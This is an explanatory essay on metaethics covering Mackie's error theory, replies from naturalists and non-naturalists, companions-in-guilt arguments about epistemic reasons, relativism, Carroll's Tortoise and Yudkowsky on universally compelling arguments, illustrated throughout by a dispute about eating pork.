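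These correlations do not show that Prinz is right. David Rose and Shaun Nichols reported in 2019 that a desire to punish makes people give more objectivist answers, which suggests that intolerance may sometimes lead to objectivism. People also tend to feel strongly about the issues they regard as objective, and those feelings could explain why they are less tolerant. Ana might become more patient with Ben's dinners after reading Wong, or she might like Wong's book because she already hates quarrelling about dinner.

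## Why did Mackie think objective values too strange to exist?

When Ana calls eating factory-farmed meat wrong, she may think Ben ought to recognise that it is wrong, whatever his own standard. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that most people who make moral judgements claim this kind of authority for them, but that nothing in the world has it. He opened *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) with the sentence "There are no objective values" and gave two main arguments for it in the first chapter. One starts from the variety of moral codes, and the other from how strange an objective value would have to be.

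Mackie titled the chapter "The Subjectivity of Values", but he was an error theorist and did not think Ana's standard makes her claim true.

### What moral claims purport to state

Mackie first argued that a claim to "objective, intrinsic, prescriptivity" had become part of what moral words conventionally mean. A prescription tells someone to do something, and many prescriptions depend on what the person wants. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, "Go to bed now" usually assumes that the listener wants a decent night's sleep, and the speaker should withdraw it if the listener doesn't. But "Don't murder children" applies even to a man who enjoys murdering them.

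Mackie accepted that some demands apply to people whatever they want. The rules of chess forbid a player to move a rook diagonally, however much he would like to. Mackie called chess and promising "institutions", and thought that people create the requirements of institutions by how they think, feel and behave. He even allowed that if a stranger is in agony, it is natural to say that her suffering gives me a reason to help, whether or not I want to. But he thought that an institution makes this way of speaking legitimate, and that logic never commits anyone to joining one.

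Mackie objected to the idea of "requirements which simply are there, in the nature of things", without any person or group having imposed them. On this understanding, Ana is claiming that the pigs' suffering itself requires Ben to stop eating them, regardless of what he wants or what his society's rules are. Mackie thought most western philosophers since Plato, as well as ordinary people, had understood moral claims this way.

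Commentators usually take Mackie to mean that every moral judgement includes this claim. In *Not Just Errors*, Moberger (2017) points out that Mackie tended to write more cautiously, of "many moral judgements" or "most people". If Moberger is right, Mackie left room for moral judgements that don't contain this error.

### The argument from relativity

Mackie did not number his premises. A reconstruction of his first argument, expanded from one by MIT OpenCourseWare, runs as follows.

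1. Moral codes differ greatly between societies, and moral disagreements are often very hard to settle.
2. The best explanation is that people's moral judgements reflect the ways of life they take part in, not that some societies perceive objective values better than others.
3. We therefore have good reason to doubt that there are objective values.

Mackie's example is monogamy. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. It is hard to believe that one society has discovered the truth about marriage while another has missed it. He acknowledged that scientists disagree too, but thought they do so because they speculate from inadequate evidence. It is unclear what evidence a polygamous society would be missing.

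Relativists conclude from the same diversity that polygamy is right by one society's standards and wrong by another's. Mackie thought each society claims objective truth for its view, so he concluded that both are mistaken. His argument from relativity therefore leads to error theory only when combined with his claim about what moral words mean.

Objectivists usually reply that both societies are applying one principle in different circumstances. Mackie answered that people make most of their moral judgements without applying general principles. They respond to some acts with immediate approval or revulsion, and other people respond to the same acts quite differently.

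This seems right about many judgements, but monogamy is an easy example for Mackie, since even objectivists may think that custom can settle how people should marry. Slavery is a harder one, because a slaveholder's way of life may explain why he approved of slavery, but it also gave him a motive to overlook what was wrong with it. *The Queerness of Objective Values* (2018), Moberger's dissertation, concludes that the argument from relativity fails and that only Mackie's other argument seriously threatens objectivism.

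### The argument from queerness

Mackie called his second argument the argument from "queerness", using the word in its older sense of strangeness. It has a metaphysical part, about what exists, and an epistemological part, about how anyone could know it. He wrote that objective values would be "entities or qualities or relations of a very strange sort", unlike anything else in the universe. To know them, people would need "some special faculty of moral perception or intuition", unlike their other ways of knowing things. The second part depends on the first, because people would need a special faculty only if there were something special to detect.

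Mackie used the ideas of two earlier philosophers to show what objective values would be like. Plato thought that anyone who knew the Form of the Good would be moved to pursue it. Samuel Clarke, writing in the early eighteenth century, thought that a situation could itself call for a particular action, with the demand, as Mackie put it, "somehow built into it". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that these examples suggest different kinds of strangeness. Plato's Good *causes* people to act, whereas people can ignore the *demands* in Clarke's situations.

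*Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a Harvard University lecture handout, reconstructs the argument by comparing it with an argument against phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed escaped from things as they burned.

| | Phlogiston | Moral values |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the concept | If phlogiston existed, all flammable bodies would store it and release it when they burned. | If moral values existed, they would be objectively prescriptive. |
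| Claim about the world | Flammable bodies store and release no such thing. | Nothing is objectively prescriptive. |
| Conclusion | There is no phlogiston. | There are no moral values. |

Mackie's argument from strangeness concerns the second row. He thought that what we have learned about the world gives us good reason to doubt that it contains objective prescriptions, though he did not claim to have found a contradiction in the idea. He discussed the argument for only a few pages, and later philosophers have disagreed about which feature of objective values he found strange.

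### Four candidates for what is strange

In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), the Swedish philosopher Jonas Olson distinguished four candidates for what makes objective values strange. His arguments are aimed at non-naturalists, who think that moral facts exist and are not facts about nature. He concluded that only the last makes a convincing argument.

The first strange feature is how moral properties depend on natural ones. If two farms are alike in every natural respect, including how they treat their animals, it can't be wrong to run one and permissible to run the other. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. We say that an act is wrong because it is cruel, and Mackie asked what this "because" refers to in the world.

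An error theorist can turn this into an argument against moral facts by appealing to Hume's Dictum, which says that there are no necessary connections between distinct properties. Suppose, as utilitarians believe, that any act that maximises happiness must be right. According to the dictum, maximising happiness and being right would then be one property, but non-naturalists say they are two. Olson thinks the dictum is too controversial to support an error theory. He also thinks a non-naturalist can explain the connection with the moral principle that maximising happiness makes acts right. If asked why it does, she can answer that this is a basic fact with no further explanation. Anyone who finds that answer unacceptable probably objects to non-natural facts in general, not to supervenience in particular.

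The second candidate for what makes objective values strange is moral knowledge. Ana can see a sow's injuries and hear her scream, but she can't see or hear that these make it wrong to eat pork. Olson takes the worry to be about knowing substantial truths without observation. Philosophers claim to know many things this way, and some claim to know that there are no abstract objects such as numbers. So this argument would threaten much of philosophy along with ethics. According to *Parsimony and the Argument from Queerness* (Morton and Sampson 2014), Olson also objects that the argument would show at most that nobody knows any moral facts, not that there are none.

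The third candidate, which fits Plato's example, is the power to motivate. Ordinary facts lack this power, as lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate. If you learn that the contents of a glass would kill someone, you will keep it from him if you want him to live, and may give it to him if you want him dead. The fact alone does not move you either way. A fact that moved everyone who knew it would be very unusual. But few non-naturalists believe that moral facts have this power. A callous or depressed person may know that she ought to help and feel no inclination to.

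Olson's remaining candidate is the categorical reason, which applies to people whatever they want. Most reasons are easy to explain. Ana has a reason to buy oat milk because she likes it in her tea, and a chess player has a reason not to move his rook diagonally because the rules forbid it. If the pigs' suffering gives Ben a reason to stop eating pork, and that reason doesn't come from his desires, a rule or a role he occupies, Olson calls it "irreducibly normative". His argument can be paraphrased in five steps.

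1. If there are moral facts, then some facts count in favour of certain acts in an irreducibly normative way.
2. It is strange for a fact to count in favour of an act in this way.
3. So moral facts would bring something strange with them.
4. If they would bring something strange with them, moral facts are themselves strange.
5. So moral facts are strange.

This is the strongest of the four versions. It does not depend on a disputed principle about properties, a doubt about all reflective knowledge, or the claim that moral knowledge always motivates. It also challenges a claim that many objectivists want to keep, that Ben has a reason to care about the pigs even if he doesn't. Olson asks what such a reason could be. Mackie seems to have had this in mind too, since he wrote in 1982 that objective prescriptions would give reasons "independent of that agent's desires or purposes".

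### A demand that nobody makes

A newer interpretation starts from Mackie's remarks about God. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), he suggested that objective values would be less puzzling if God existed. Because people have purposes, they see things as needing to be done. If the need were in the things themselves, it would be natural to suppose that a mind with purposes had put it there. Mackie was an atheist, so he could not accept this explanation.

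On this interpretation, the strange thing is that there is a correct way to live at all. Humans would be meant to live one way rather than another, even though nobody intended them to. The philosopher Richard Garner similarly wrote in 1990 that it is "hard to make sense of a demand without a demander".

This newer version has two advantages over Olson's. Some objectivists think morality requires things of Ben even if he has no reason to comply. They can reject Olson's first step, but they still have to explain how a requirement can exist if no person or institution imposes it. The newer version also doesn't cast doubt on our reasons for believing things, which may be just as independent of our desires as moral reasons are supposed to be.

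But non-naturalists need not accept that anyone is *meant* to live in a certain way. Ana can think that a pig's pain counts against hurting it without thinking that Ben has a purpose he is meant to fulfil. If asked what "counts against" means, she will probably say that the pain is a reason not to hurt the pig, which returns us to Olson's version of the problem. Olson's version is therefore the better one, though Mackie may well have had both in mind.

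### Morality without special authority

Naturalists think moral properties are natural properties. Some compare wrongness to water. People knew about water long before they discovered it was H2O, and they might similarly discover that wrongness is, say, the property of causing avoidable suffering. Ana could then detect wrongness by finding out whether the pigs suffer. She would need no special faculty, and nobody would have to explain how two separate properties are connected.

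David Brink, who defended moral realism against Mackie in 1984, denied that moral facts must give everyone a reason to act. He thought whether they give someone a reason depends on that person's desires or interests. On this view, Ben acts wrongly if his dinner has the relevant natural property, but he may have no reason to stop. Brink could still say that morality requires Ben to stop, since a requirement can apply to someone who has no reason to meet it.

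Mackie thought that naturalists left out the authority that moral claims seem to have. In 1980 he wrote that it would be odd to call one act right and another wrong and then add, "but of course it is entirely up to you" which to prefer. Suppose Ben agrees that pig farming causes avoidable suffering but asks why that should stop him. A naturalist like Brink can appeal to something Ben cares about, but if Ben cares about nothing relevant, the naturalist has no further reason to offer. Townend accepts something like this in a thesis on the argument from queerness and suggests that moral reasons may be more like our other reasons than philosophers usually think.

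Naturalists of this kind agree with Mackie that the world contains no objective prescriptions. They disagree with him about whether moral claims need them.

In "The Error in the Error Theory" (2008), Finlay, a contextualist, denies that people claim absolute authority when they make moral judgements. He thinks speakers usually expect their listeners to share their standards. Error theorists reply that people keep arguing about morality even with opponents who seem to have different fundamental values, which would be odd if they were only saying what follows from their own values.

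Finlay answers that we hardly ever meet anyone who shares few or none of our values. Olson thinks Finlay underestimates how deep many public disputes go, such as those between feminists and conservatives or between socialists and neoliberals. Daan Evers, reviewing Olson's *Moral Error Theory* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, finds this unconvincing, because such opponents may still share enough values to make arguing worthwhile. Ana and Ben, for example, disagree about pigs, but both oppose harming persons, and much of what they say to each other relies on that.

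Olson has a better argument, which concerns claims about standards themselves. Suppose a woman whose fundamental moral standard is utilitarianism says, "Utilitarianism is the correct moral standard." If she means only that it is correct by her own standard, she has said that utilitarianism is correct according to utilitarianism. This is trivial, but she surely thinks she has said something informative that other people could deny. On this reading, it would also be impossible for any fundamental standard to be mistaken.

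Evers replies that people don't always know what their own standards are. When the woman wonders which moral standard is correct, she may be wondering which one fits her most fundamental values. It may take her years to work out that these values are utilitarian, which explains why her claim seems informative even if it follows from what she already valued. But this reply doesn't explain why she thinks a Kantian who has thought just as carefully about his own values is wrong.

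Olson also argues that morality would have regulated behaviour better if people believed that its demands were independent of their desires and customs. Evolution may therefore have favoured moral language that expresses this belief. Evers doubts that the belief would make much difference. Someone who became convinced that no one had invented the rules of etiquette would perhaps follow them more carefully only if other people punished her for breaking them. He adds that emotions probably motivate people more than beliefs about objectivity do.

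The claim about meaning is therefore the less secure part of Mackie's argument, and experiments on what ordinary people think about morality have not settled it. If many people claimed objective authority for many of their judgements, that would be enough for a limited error theory. But Ana could then avoid the error by making clear that she claimed no such authority.

### Accepting a distinctive kind of fact

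Non-naturalists can agree with Mackie about what moral claims mean, and even that moral facts would be unlike any other facts, but they deny that this is a reason to reject moral facts. Mark Platts observed in 1980 that neutrinos, aardvarks and impressionist paintings are strange too. Olson answers that these things stop seeming strange once we see how they fit into the natural world and help to explain what we observe.

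Morton and Sampson argue that being different from everything else is not evidence against a thing's existence. If a physical thing were added to a world that had none, it would be fundamentally different in kind from everything already there. If such a difference were a good reason to deny that something exists, we would have to deny that physical things exist as well.

Olson accepts that a non-naturalist may reasonably see nothing strange about irreducibly normative reasons. He therefore adds a second stage to his argument, explaining moral belief without assuming that any moral belief is true. Natural selection favoured people who kept agreements, returned favours, looked after close relatives and punished those who broke important rules. People kept these habits more reliably if they thought the rules applied to everyone regardless of what they wanted, since losing interest in a rule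 would then not exempt anyone from it. If this explains why people believe in moral facts, we don't need to assume that the facts exist. Olson appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more kinds of things than we need to explain what we find.

Evers concludes that the argument no longer depends on strangeness. He has a point, because Occam's razor would count just as much against unnecessary facts that were ordinary.

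Morton and Sampson also question this use of the razor. They argue that evidence *E* favours error theory only if we would be more likely to find it if error theory were true:

P(*E* | error theory is true) > P(*E* | error theory is false)

Evolution led people to believe in categorical reasons, and this belief would have helped our ancestors to cooperate whether or not there were any such reasons. Non-natural moral facts would not have changed who survived, so Morton and Sampson see no reason to think the belief was more or less likely to evolve if categorical reasons exist. If it was equally likely either way, the evolutionary explanation is not evidence for or against them.

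A critic might worry that this defence would protect almost anything. Morton and Sampson consider "Sneaky Witches", who can do magic only when there is no chance of leaving any evidence. Nothing we observe could make their existence less likely, but surely we should believe that there are none. Morton and Sampson are not so sure, and suggest that we should merely not believe in Sneaky Witches, without believing that they don't exist.

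Even if non-naturalists are right about this, they still need a positive reason to believe in moral facts. Many appeal to moral claims that seem more certain than any philosophical theory. Moberger's example is that it is wrong to set fire to a cat for fun. A non-naturalist can say that if error theory implies this isn't wrong, we should reject error theory.

Olson can reply that evolution and upbringing would have made us certain of this even if it were untrue, so our certainty is not good evidence. Moberger thinks this reply is self-defeating, because it seems to rely on the principle that we should trust a belief only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why we hold it. The truth of that principle is probably not part of the best explanation of why anyone believes it, so by its own standard we shouldn't trust it.

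Non-naturalists can therefore resist the argument from queerness, but they rely heavily on their confidence in particular moral judgements. This is reassuring when Ana and Ben discuss the burning cat, since they are equally sure that burning it is wrong. It helps less when they argue about pork, because each is confident and neither can use that confidence to persuade the other.

### What error theorists do with morality

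Mackie stopped believing in objective values but still spent most of his book defending moral views. He held that morality is "not to be discovered but to be made". He thought its main function is to counteract people's limited sympathy for others and their focus on their own ends, so he concluded that we should judge moral rules by what they would do for us. He rejected act utilitarianism, which tells people to do whatever produces the most happiness overall, because he thought it was "wholly impracticable", not because it contradicted a moral truth he had discovered.

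Mackie's statement that promises ought to be kept may seem inconsistent with his argument that moral claims are untrue. Moberger thinks that Mackie had a second kind of moral judgement in mind. Someone speaking *within* an institution such as promising states what it requires and expresses her support for it. She can do this without believing that anything is objectively required. If this interpretation is right, Mackie can say that it is wrong to burn cats, and error theory applies only to people who claim something more. In *Reinventing Ethics*, Ridge builds on Moberger's work and argues that Mackie took words such as "good" and "ought" to depend systematically on context.

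Ana and Ben could argue in Mackie's way about which farming rules to adopt. They might disagree about whether banning narrow crates would make food too expensive, or whether farmers would obey the ban. These are factual questions, so either could be mistaken. They could also appeal to interests they share, such as avoiding infections. But, as with Copp's theory, rules chosen to benefit people might not protect pigs. Ana can try to extend Ben's sympathies, but she can't tell him that he is failing to see a value that already exists.

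In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Richard Joyce argued that people should stop believing moral claims but might do well to keep using them as a kind of make-believe. He compared this to someone who wants to exercise and tells herself that she *must* do fifty sit-ups a day. She would admit, if asked seriously, that this isn't true, but the thought keeps her from making excuses when she feels lazy. In the same way, a person who thinks of stealing as forbidden may resist a temptation to steal that would harm her in the long run.

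Philosophers call this view fictionalism. It allows for a kind of moral reasoning, since people can draw valid inferences about a story and make mistakes about it. But Ben's dinner is wrong in Ana's story and not in his own. To decide which story to adopt, they would have to step outside both and ask which is more useful to them, as Mackie recommended.

Olson thinks that the benefits of make-believe are unclear, and that it would take effort to avoid sliding back into real belief. He recommends conservationism, the view that people should keep their moral beliefs in everyday life and doubt them only in settings such as a philosophy seminar. A real belief that stealing is wrong should strengthen a person's self-control more than a pretended one, and people can use moral assertions to convey demands. On this view, Ana can sincerely tell Ben over dinner that he is acting wrongly, and deny the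 next morning that anything is wrong.

This proposal would change everyday moral argument the least. But Ana would have to keep beliefs because they are useful, even though she has concluded that they are untrue. If Ben knows the same philosophical arguments, he can remind her of this whenever she seems to be winning.

Garner would prefer to give up moral language and moral belief altogether. In "Abolishing Morality" (2007), he argued that moral talk makes conflicts harder to resolve, because people who think they are objectively right are less willing to compromise. Enoch thinks such people are often justified in standing their ground. Garner does not believe that anyone is objectively right, so he sees their stubbornness as harmful and unjustified. Olson replies that it isn't clear that moral language does more harm than good, an empirical question that philosophers cannot settle by reflection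 alone.

If Ana took Garner's advice, she would stop telling Ben that eating pork is wrong. She could still describe how the sows live, tell him that she hates it and ask him to stop eating pork. She could also point out that he would be horrified to see a dog treated that way. Any of this might move Ben. If none of it did, Ana could no longer say that he ought to be moved, though an error theorist would add that such a claim was never true.

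## If moral reasons are doubtful, are reasons for belief doubtful too?

Ana can take Garner's advice, stop saying that eating pork is wrong, and still argue with Ben about facts. Suppose she shows him a careful study which found that crowded pig farms breed infections that kill people. Ben likes bacon and would rather not believe it, but Ana thinks the study gives him a reason to. That reason would not depend on anything he wants, so it looks like one of the categorical reasons that error theorists find too strange to exist. If they reject all such reasons, they may have to say that nobody has a reason to believe anything.

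Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument. Its proponents defend something suspect, in this case moral reasons, by pointing out that something nobody wants to give up has the same suspicious features. Terence Cuneo developed the argument at length in *The Normative Web* (2007).

### Cuneo's argument

Cuneo compares moral facts with epistemic facts, which concern what people have reason to believe. As Fletcher (2009) explains in *Uneasy Companions*, Cuneo argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either, and that since there are epistemic facts, there are moral facts too. Cosker-Rowland's *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons* states a similar argument in terms of categorical reasons, roughly as follows.

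1. If error theory is true, there are no categorical reasons.
2. If there are no categorical reasons, nobody has a reason to believe anything.
3. But people do have reasons to believe things.
4. So there are categorical reasons, and error theory is false.

In support of step 2, Cosker-Rowland points out that dinosaur bones seem to give everyone a reason to believe that dinosaurs once existed, including people who would rather not believe it. Cuneo lists six features that make philosophers suspicious of moral facts and argues that epistemic facts share them all. For example, both are hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world, and people disagree deeply about whether religious beliefs are credible, just as they do about morality.

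To support step 3, Cuneo asks whether anyone has a reason to believe that there are no reasons for belief. If someone does, the view is self-refuting. If nobody does, a person who rejects the view makes no rational mistake. Cuneo adds that no belief would then be more justified than another, and there could be no arguments for anything.

This would undermine factual argument as much as moral argument. Ana's study would not support her conclusion, and Ben would reason no worse if he rejected it because of a dream. Mackie's own arguments would support nothing either.

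Even if Cuneo's argument succeeds, steps 1 to 4 show only that *some* reasons are categorical. They remove one ground for doubting that the pigs' suffering gives Ben a reason to stop eating pork, but they do not show that the suffering gives him such a reason.

### Reasons as evidence

Heathwood believes in irreducible moral facts and would have liked Cuneo to be right. But in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity* (2018), he holds that facts about reasonable belief are just facts about what is probable given a person's evidence.

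Heathwood compares two disagreements. In the first, a hedonist who thinks that every pleasure is good in itself meets someone who denies that pleasure in another person's pain is good. The hedonist will think this person is mistaken, but not that he fails to understand the word "good". In the second, Sally looks out of her window and sees wet streets. She agrees that, given everything she knows, it very probably rained, but denies that it is reasonable for her to believe that it rained. Sally sounds as if she does not understand the word "reasonable". Heathwood concludes that "reasonable to believe" and "probable given the evidence" describe the same fact, whereas no description of natural facts means the same as "good".

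James Lenman suggests a similar account in his review of Cuneo's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. To say that *A* is a reason to believe *B* is often just to say that *A* makes *B* more probable, given some background evidence *e*:

P(*B* | *A* and *e*) > P(*B* | *e*)

On this account, the study gives Ben a reason to believe in the infections because they are more probable given the study than without it. This is true whatever he wants, and it is no more mysterious than smoke making fire more likely.

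Cosker-Rowland gives the counterexample that being in her office today makes it slightly more likely that she will die there today, but doesn't seem to be a reason to believe that she will. Heathwood replies that it is a very weak reason, which other evidence easily outweighs. He imagines two people who irrationally believe that he will die in his office today, one of whom knows that he is not going in. That person is more irrational than the other, so the other must have had at least one thing in favour of his belief.

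Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou defend the comparison with morality in *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity* (2018). In an example that Heathwood discusses, someone walks into a room and sees what looks like a table, but doesn't notice a small placard warning that it is a painted illusion. It seems reasonable for her to believe that there is a table, although the placard makes this unlikely. Cuneo and Kyriacou think Heathwood must therefore restrict his account to the evidence a person *ought* to consider, which would bring back the kind of fact he wanted to explain away. Heathwood answers that a placard she has not read is not part of her evidence. This deals with the example, but he leaves it to other philosophers to work out what it is to have evidence.

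Cowie (2015), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, argues that the comparison with morality fails whether or not Heathwood is right. If a reason to believe something is just evidence for it, reasons for belief are not strange in the way that moral reasons are, and step 2 is false. If a reason is something more than evidence, step 3 will not persuade error theorists, because they can accept that there is evidence for a belief but deny that there is a reason to hold it. For example, they will agree that a departure board makes it likely that the train leaves at 8.25, but deny that it gives anyone a categorical reason to believe this.

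Cowie himself thinks a reason for belief is more than evidence, because some truths are trivial. Suppose Ben comes across evidence about how many bristles a certain pig has, which interests nobody and affects nothing. The evidence counts in favour of the *truth* of some answer, but it is harder to see why it counts in favour of Ben's *believing* that answer.

Cuneo's supporters can ask why reasons for belief should reduce to ordinary facts if moral reasons do not. Cowie suggests, as one answer, that belief aims at truth. A belief succeeds if it is true, so evidence of its truth bears on whether it succeeds. A desire, by contrast, succeeds if it is satisfied, and Caligula's desire to torture people can be satisfied like any other.

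*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) raises two difficulties for accounts of this kind. The first is that the aim is hard to state. If the aim is to avoid false beliefs, the safest course is to believe nothing. If it is to acquire true beliefs, people have an epistemic reason to breathe, since staying alive helps them learn things. Heathwood can avoid this difficulty because his account concerns the evidence for a particular claim and mentions no aim.

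The other difficulty is more serious. If belief's function can explain reasons for belief, perhaps morality's function can explain moral reasons, as Copp thinks. An error theorist will answer that people claim more authority for morality than Copp's theory provides. But Ana seemed to claim the same authority for the study when she said it gave Ben a reason whether he liked it or not. An error theorist who takes Ana literally about pigs but reinterprets what she says about evidence needs to explain why.

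An error theorist could also reject fewer reasons. In a later paper, *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*, Rowland argues that there are no irreducible "second-personal" reasons, which depend on one person's authority to make demands of another. Ana's study can be a reason for belief without anyone demanding anything, so this version of error theory does not reject reasons for belief. But this version applies to moral claims only if they involve such demands, and Ana might say that the pigs' pain counts against hurting them whether or not anyone has the authority to demand that Ben stop.

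### Sound arguments without reasons to believe

Error theorists can also accept that there are no categorical reasons for belief. Olson asks in *Error theory and reasons for belief* (2011) how undesirable Cuneo's three results are. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, so an argument for error theory could be sound even if nobody had a categorical reason to accept its conclusion. Fletcher likewise points out that an error theorist can offer evidence for her view without supposing that evidence gives anyone a categorical reason for belief.

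This answers the charge of self-refutation, and even *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, which rejects the view, accepts that it does not imply its own falsehood. But the view is still hard to believe, because it implies that someone looking at her own hands has no categorical reason to believe she has hands. Most people will be more confident that this is wrong than that every step in the argument for it is right. Similarly, people who first hear Zeno's arguments against motion still believe in motion before they find the flaw. Cosker-Rowland adds that knowledge requires justification, so if nobody had reasons for belief, nobody would know anything. Cowie replies on the error theorist's behalf that knowledge may require only evidence.

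The philosopher Bart Streumer thinks that nobody can fully believe the view, because anyone who understood it would have to believe that there was no reason to believe it. He thinks this explains why the view seems incredible even if it is true. But people may be able to hold beliefs that they think they have no reason for. A sceptical professor might convince a student that none of her beliefs is justified, and the student might still believe that her bus leaves at six.

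If Olson is right, Ana can still say that the study makes her conclusion more probable and that the conclusion follows from premises she and Ben both accept. A doctored film might change Ben's mind just as effectively, but anyone who knew she had doctored it would see that it did not make her conclusion more probable. So evidence differs from trickery even if no one has a categorical reason to prefer evidence.

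Olson also allows for hypothetical reasons, which depend on what a person wants. Ben wants to stay healthy, so he has a hypothetical reason to find out whether his dinner could start an epidemic. To show how widely such reasons apply, Lenman imagines a thorough and accurate book about catching fish. Intelligent cows admire its accuracy but have no use for it, while intelligent seals treat it as advice. Lenman thinks all human beings are like the seals when it comes to evidence, because they need true beliefs to get almost anything they want.

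Cosker-Rowland gives an example of someone who may not. Ella wants only peace of mind and is so fragile that she keeps it by refusing to think about anything upsetting. She has very good evidence that her father has cancer. Most people would say she has some reason to believe he does, even if she has stronger reasons not to think about it. Olson can say that the evidence makes the cancer likely, but not that it gives Ella a reason to believe in it regardless of what she wants.

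Hypothetical reasons may need explaining too. If Ben wants to pass an exam and knows that he must read a book tonight to do so, he seems to have a reason to read it even if he would rather watch television. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* argues that if this reason consists only of his desire and the fact about the book, he can never be irrational. On that view, if he doesn't read the book, he must have cared too little about passing or not appreciated that he had to read it, and neither is a failure of practical reason. An error theorist could reply that people call Ben irrational because he defeats his own aims, and that this description doesn't assume a categorical reason.

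Persuasion can therefore be rational in the sense that it works by evidence and valid inference, and most people's aims give them reason to care about both. Ana cannot say that Ben must care about the truth whatever he wants, but she will rarely need to. Arguing about the pigs' suffering is harder for her, because Ben could have almost any aim without needing to care whether they suffer.

### Is relativism itself only relatively true?

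Relativists face a parallel objection. They often argue that moral truth is relative because some moral disputes have no rational resolution. But philosophers have argued about relativism since Plato attacked Protagoras, and they have not resolved that dispute either. By the same reasoning, relativism would be true only relative to some standard, and objectivists could reject it by their own standard.

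The more common reply is to restrict relativism to morality. "Moral truth is relative" is a claim about moral claims, not a moral claim like "polygamy is wrong", so it can be true absolutely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most moral relativists reject relativism about truth in general and contrast morality with science. This removes the contradiction, but relativists then have to accept that a dispute can have one correct answer even if no argument settles it. An objectivist can say the same about the dispute over pork. To justify treating the two disputes differently, relativists need a reason that applies only to morality, such as Wong's claim that different moral codes can fulfil morality's function equally well.

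Other relativists accept the conclusion. They hold that all truth or justification is relative to a conceptual framework, and that relativism is true or justified relative to their own. This position is consistent, and they can still try to persuade objectivists who share enough of their framework. But an objectivist who does not share it can agree that relativism is true relative to the relativists' framework and still reject it. The view also makes the findings of physics relative, which many people find harder to accept than relativism about morality.

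The original objection gives objectivists little support, because philosophers dispute objectivism too. If lasting disagreement about a theory were enough to reject it, we would have to reject every theory in metaethics.

### The Tortoise's notebook

Even a perfectly good argument persuades only someone who is disposed to draw its conclusion. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote the *Alice* books, showed this in a short dialogue of 1895, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". It starts from a simple argument about a triangle:

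- A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z. So those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has Achilles write it in a notebook, and still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise has yet to accept Z.

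Philosophers usually conclude that a rule of inference is not another premise. Following the rule means accepting Z on the basis of A and B, and the Tortoise can accept any number of further premises without doing this. An objectivist faces a similar problem when she argues with Gibbard's coherent Caligula. She can add that he has a categorical reason to stop torturing people, but if a child's agony does not move him, this claim may not move him either, even if he accepts it.

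### Minds that no argument moves

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, argues more generally that no argument, however convincing, would persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and its agreement with an argument is a physical event, such as a transistor producing a positive voltage. Someone could build a nearly identical system in which the same transistor produced a negative voltage at that moment, and so did not agree. Yudkowsky thinks an argument's power to compel comes from the mind that processes it, not from the argument itself. He is partly warning against the hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would discover the right morality and obey it.

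He makes the same point about learning from evidence. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A common rule for estimating the chance that the next ball will be red is to add one to the number of red balls and two to the total:

(4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 5/7

Another mind could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7, because it began with different assumptions about the barrel. For example, it might have been certain from the start that the barrel held six balls of each colour and that nobody was putting any back. Two of the seven remaining balls would then be red. Taking away all of a mind's starting assumptions would leave what Yudkowsky calls a rock, rather than a perfectly neutral judge.

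He concludes that agreement among all possible minds can't be what makes an argument valid or a belief justified, but not that every opinion is as good as any other. This weakens a common argument against moral objectivity, which holds that a moral claim is merely relative if some mind rejects it. Nobody can talk the Tortoise into accepting Z, yet few people conclude that the sides of the triangle are equal only for those who think so. Likewise, the fact that nobody can talk Caligula out of torture isn't enough to show that moral claims against it are merely relative. It doesn't show that those claims are objectively true either.

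Ethics and logic still differ, because someone can reject moral reasons and still investigate the world. Caligula draws conclusions as well as anyone and might be excellent at anatomy, but the Tortoise cannot investigate anything if he never draws conclusions from what he accepts. Ana and Ben can find out together whether farms breed infections while disagreeing about whether the pigs' suffering matters. They could not do so if they disagreed about which conclusions follow from which premises, or about whether past infections were any guide to future ones.

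Hallvard Lillehammer, whose work Fletcher discusses alongside Cuneo's, similarly distinguishes between concepts people can reasonably refuse to use, such as the one behind a sexual insult, and concepts like contradiction, which anyone would be mistaken to think she can do without. Fletcher adds that it is hard to imagine a coherent set of rules for belief that differs from ours as much as moral codes seem to differ from one another. Yudkowsky's second mind, which always expects the future to be unlike the past, follows one rule that such a set might include. But that mind would expect the food it ate safely yesterday to poison it tomorrow and would probably not live long, while societies with very different moral codes have lasted for centuries.

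This means that enquiry requires agreement about logic and evidence but not about whether it is wrong to eat pigs, though it doesn't prove that the rules of logic hold independently of the creatures who need them. Enquiry may also require some moral agreement, since Ana and Ben could learn little from each other if they both faked their results. But a rule against faking results would not tell Ben what to eat, and even someone with Caligula's values could follow it.

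## Would better-informed people come to share the same values?

Ana and Ben can find out together whether farms breed infections, because the answer doesn't depend on what either of them thinks. Some subjectivists think that people can investigate their own values in a similar way. On their view, moral truth depends on a person's idealised preferences, and Ben may know as little about his own as he does about infections.

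### Why look beyond actual preferences

Simple subjectivism makes people almost infallible about morality and, as *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out, leaves them nothing to gain from reflection. Idealisation allows for mistakes, including some that go beyond false beliefs and contradictions. Ben may know that sows live in crates without ever having pictured it. He may enjoy mocking vegetarians but wish he didn't. When his opinions about dogs and pigs conflict, there may be a fact about which one he would give up if he thought it through.

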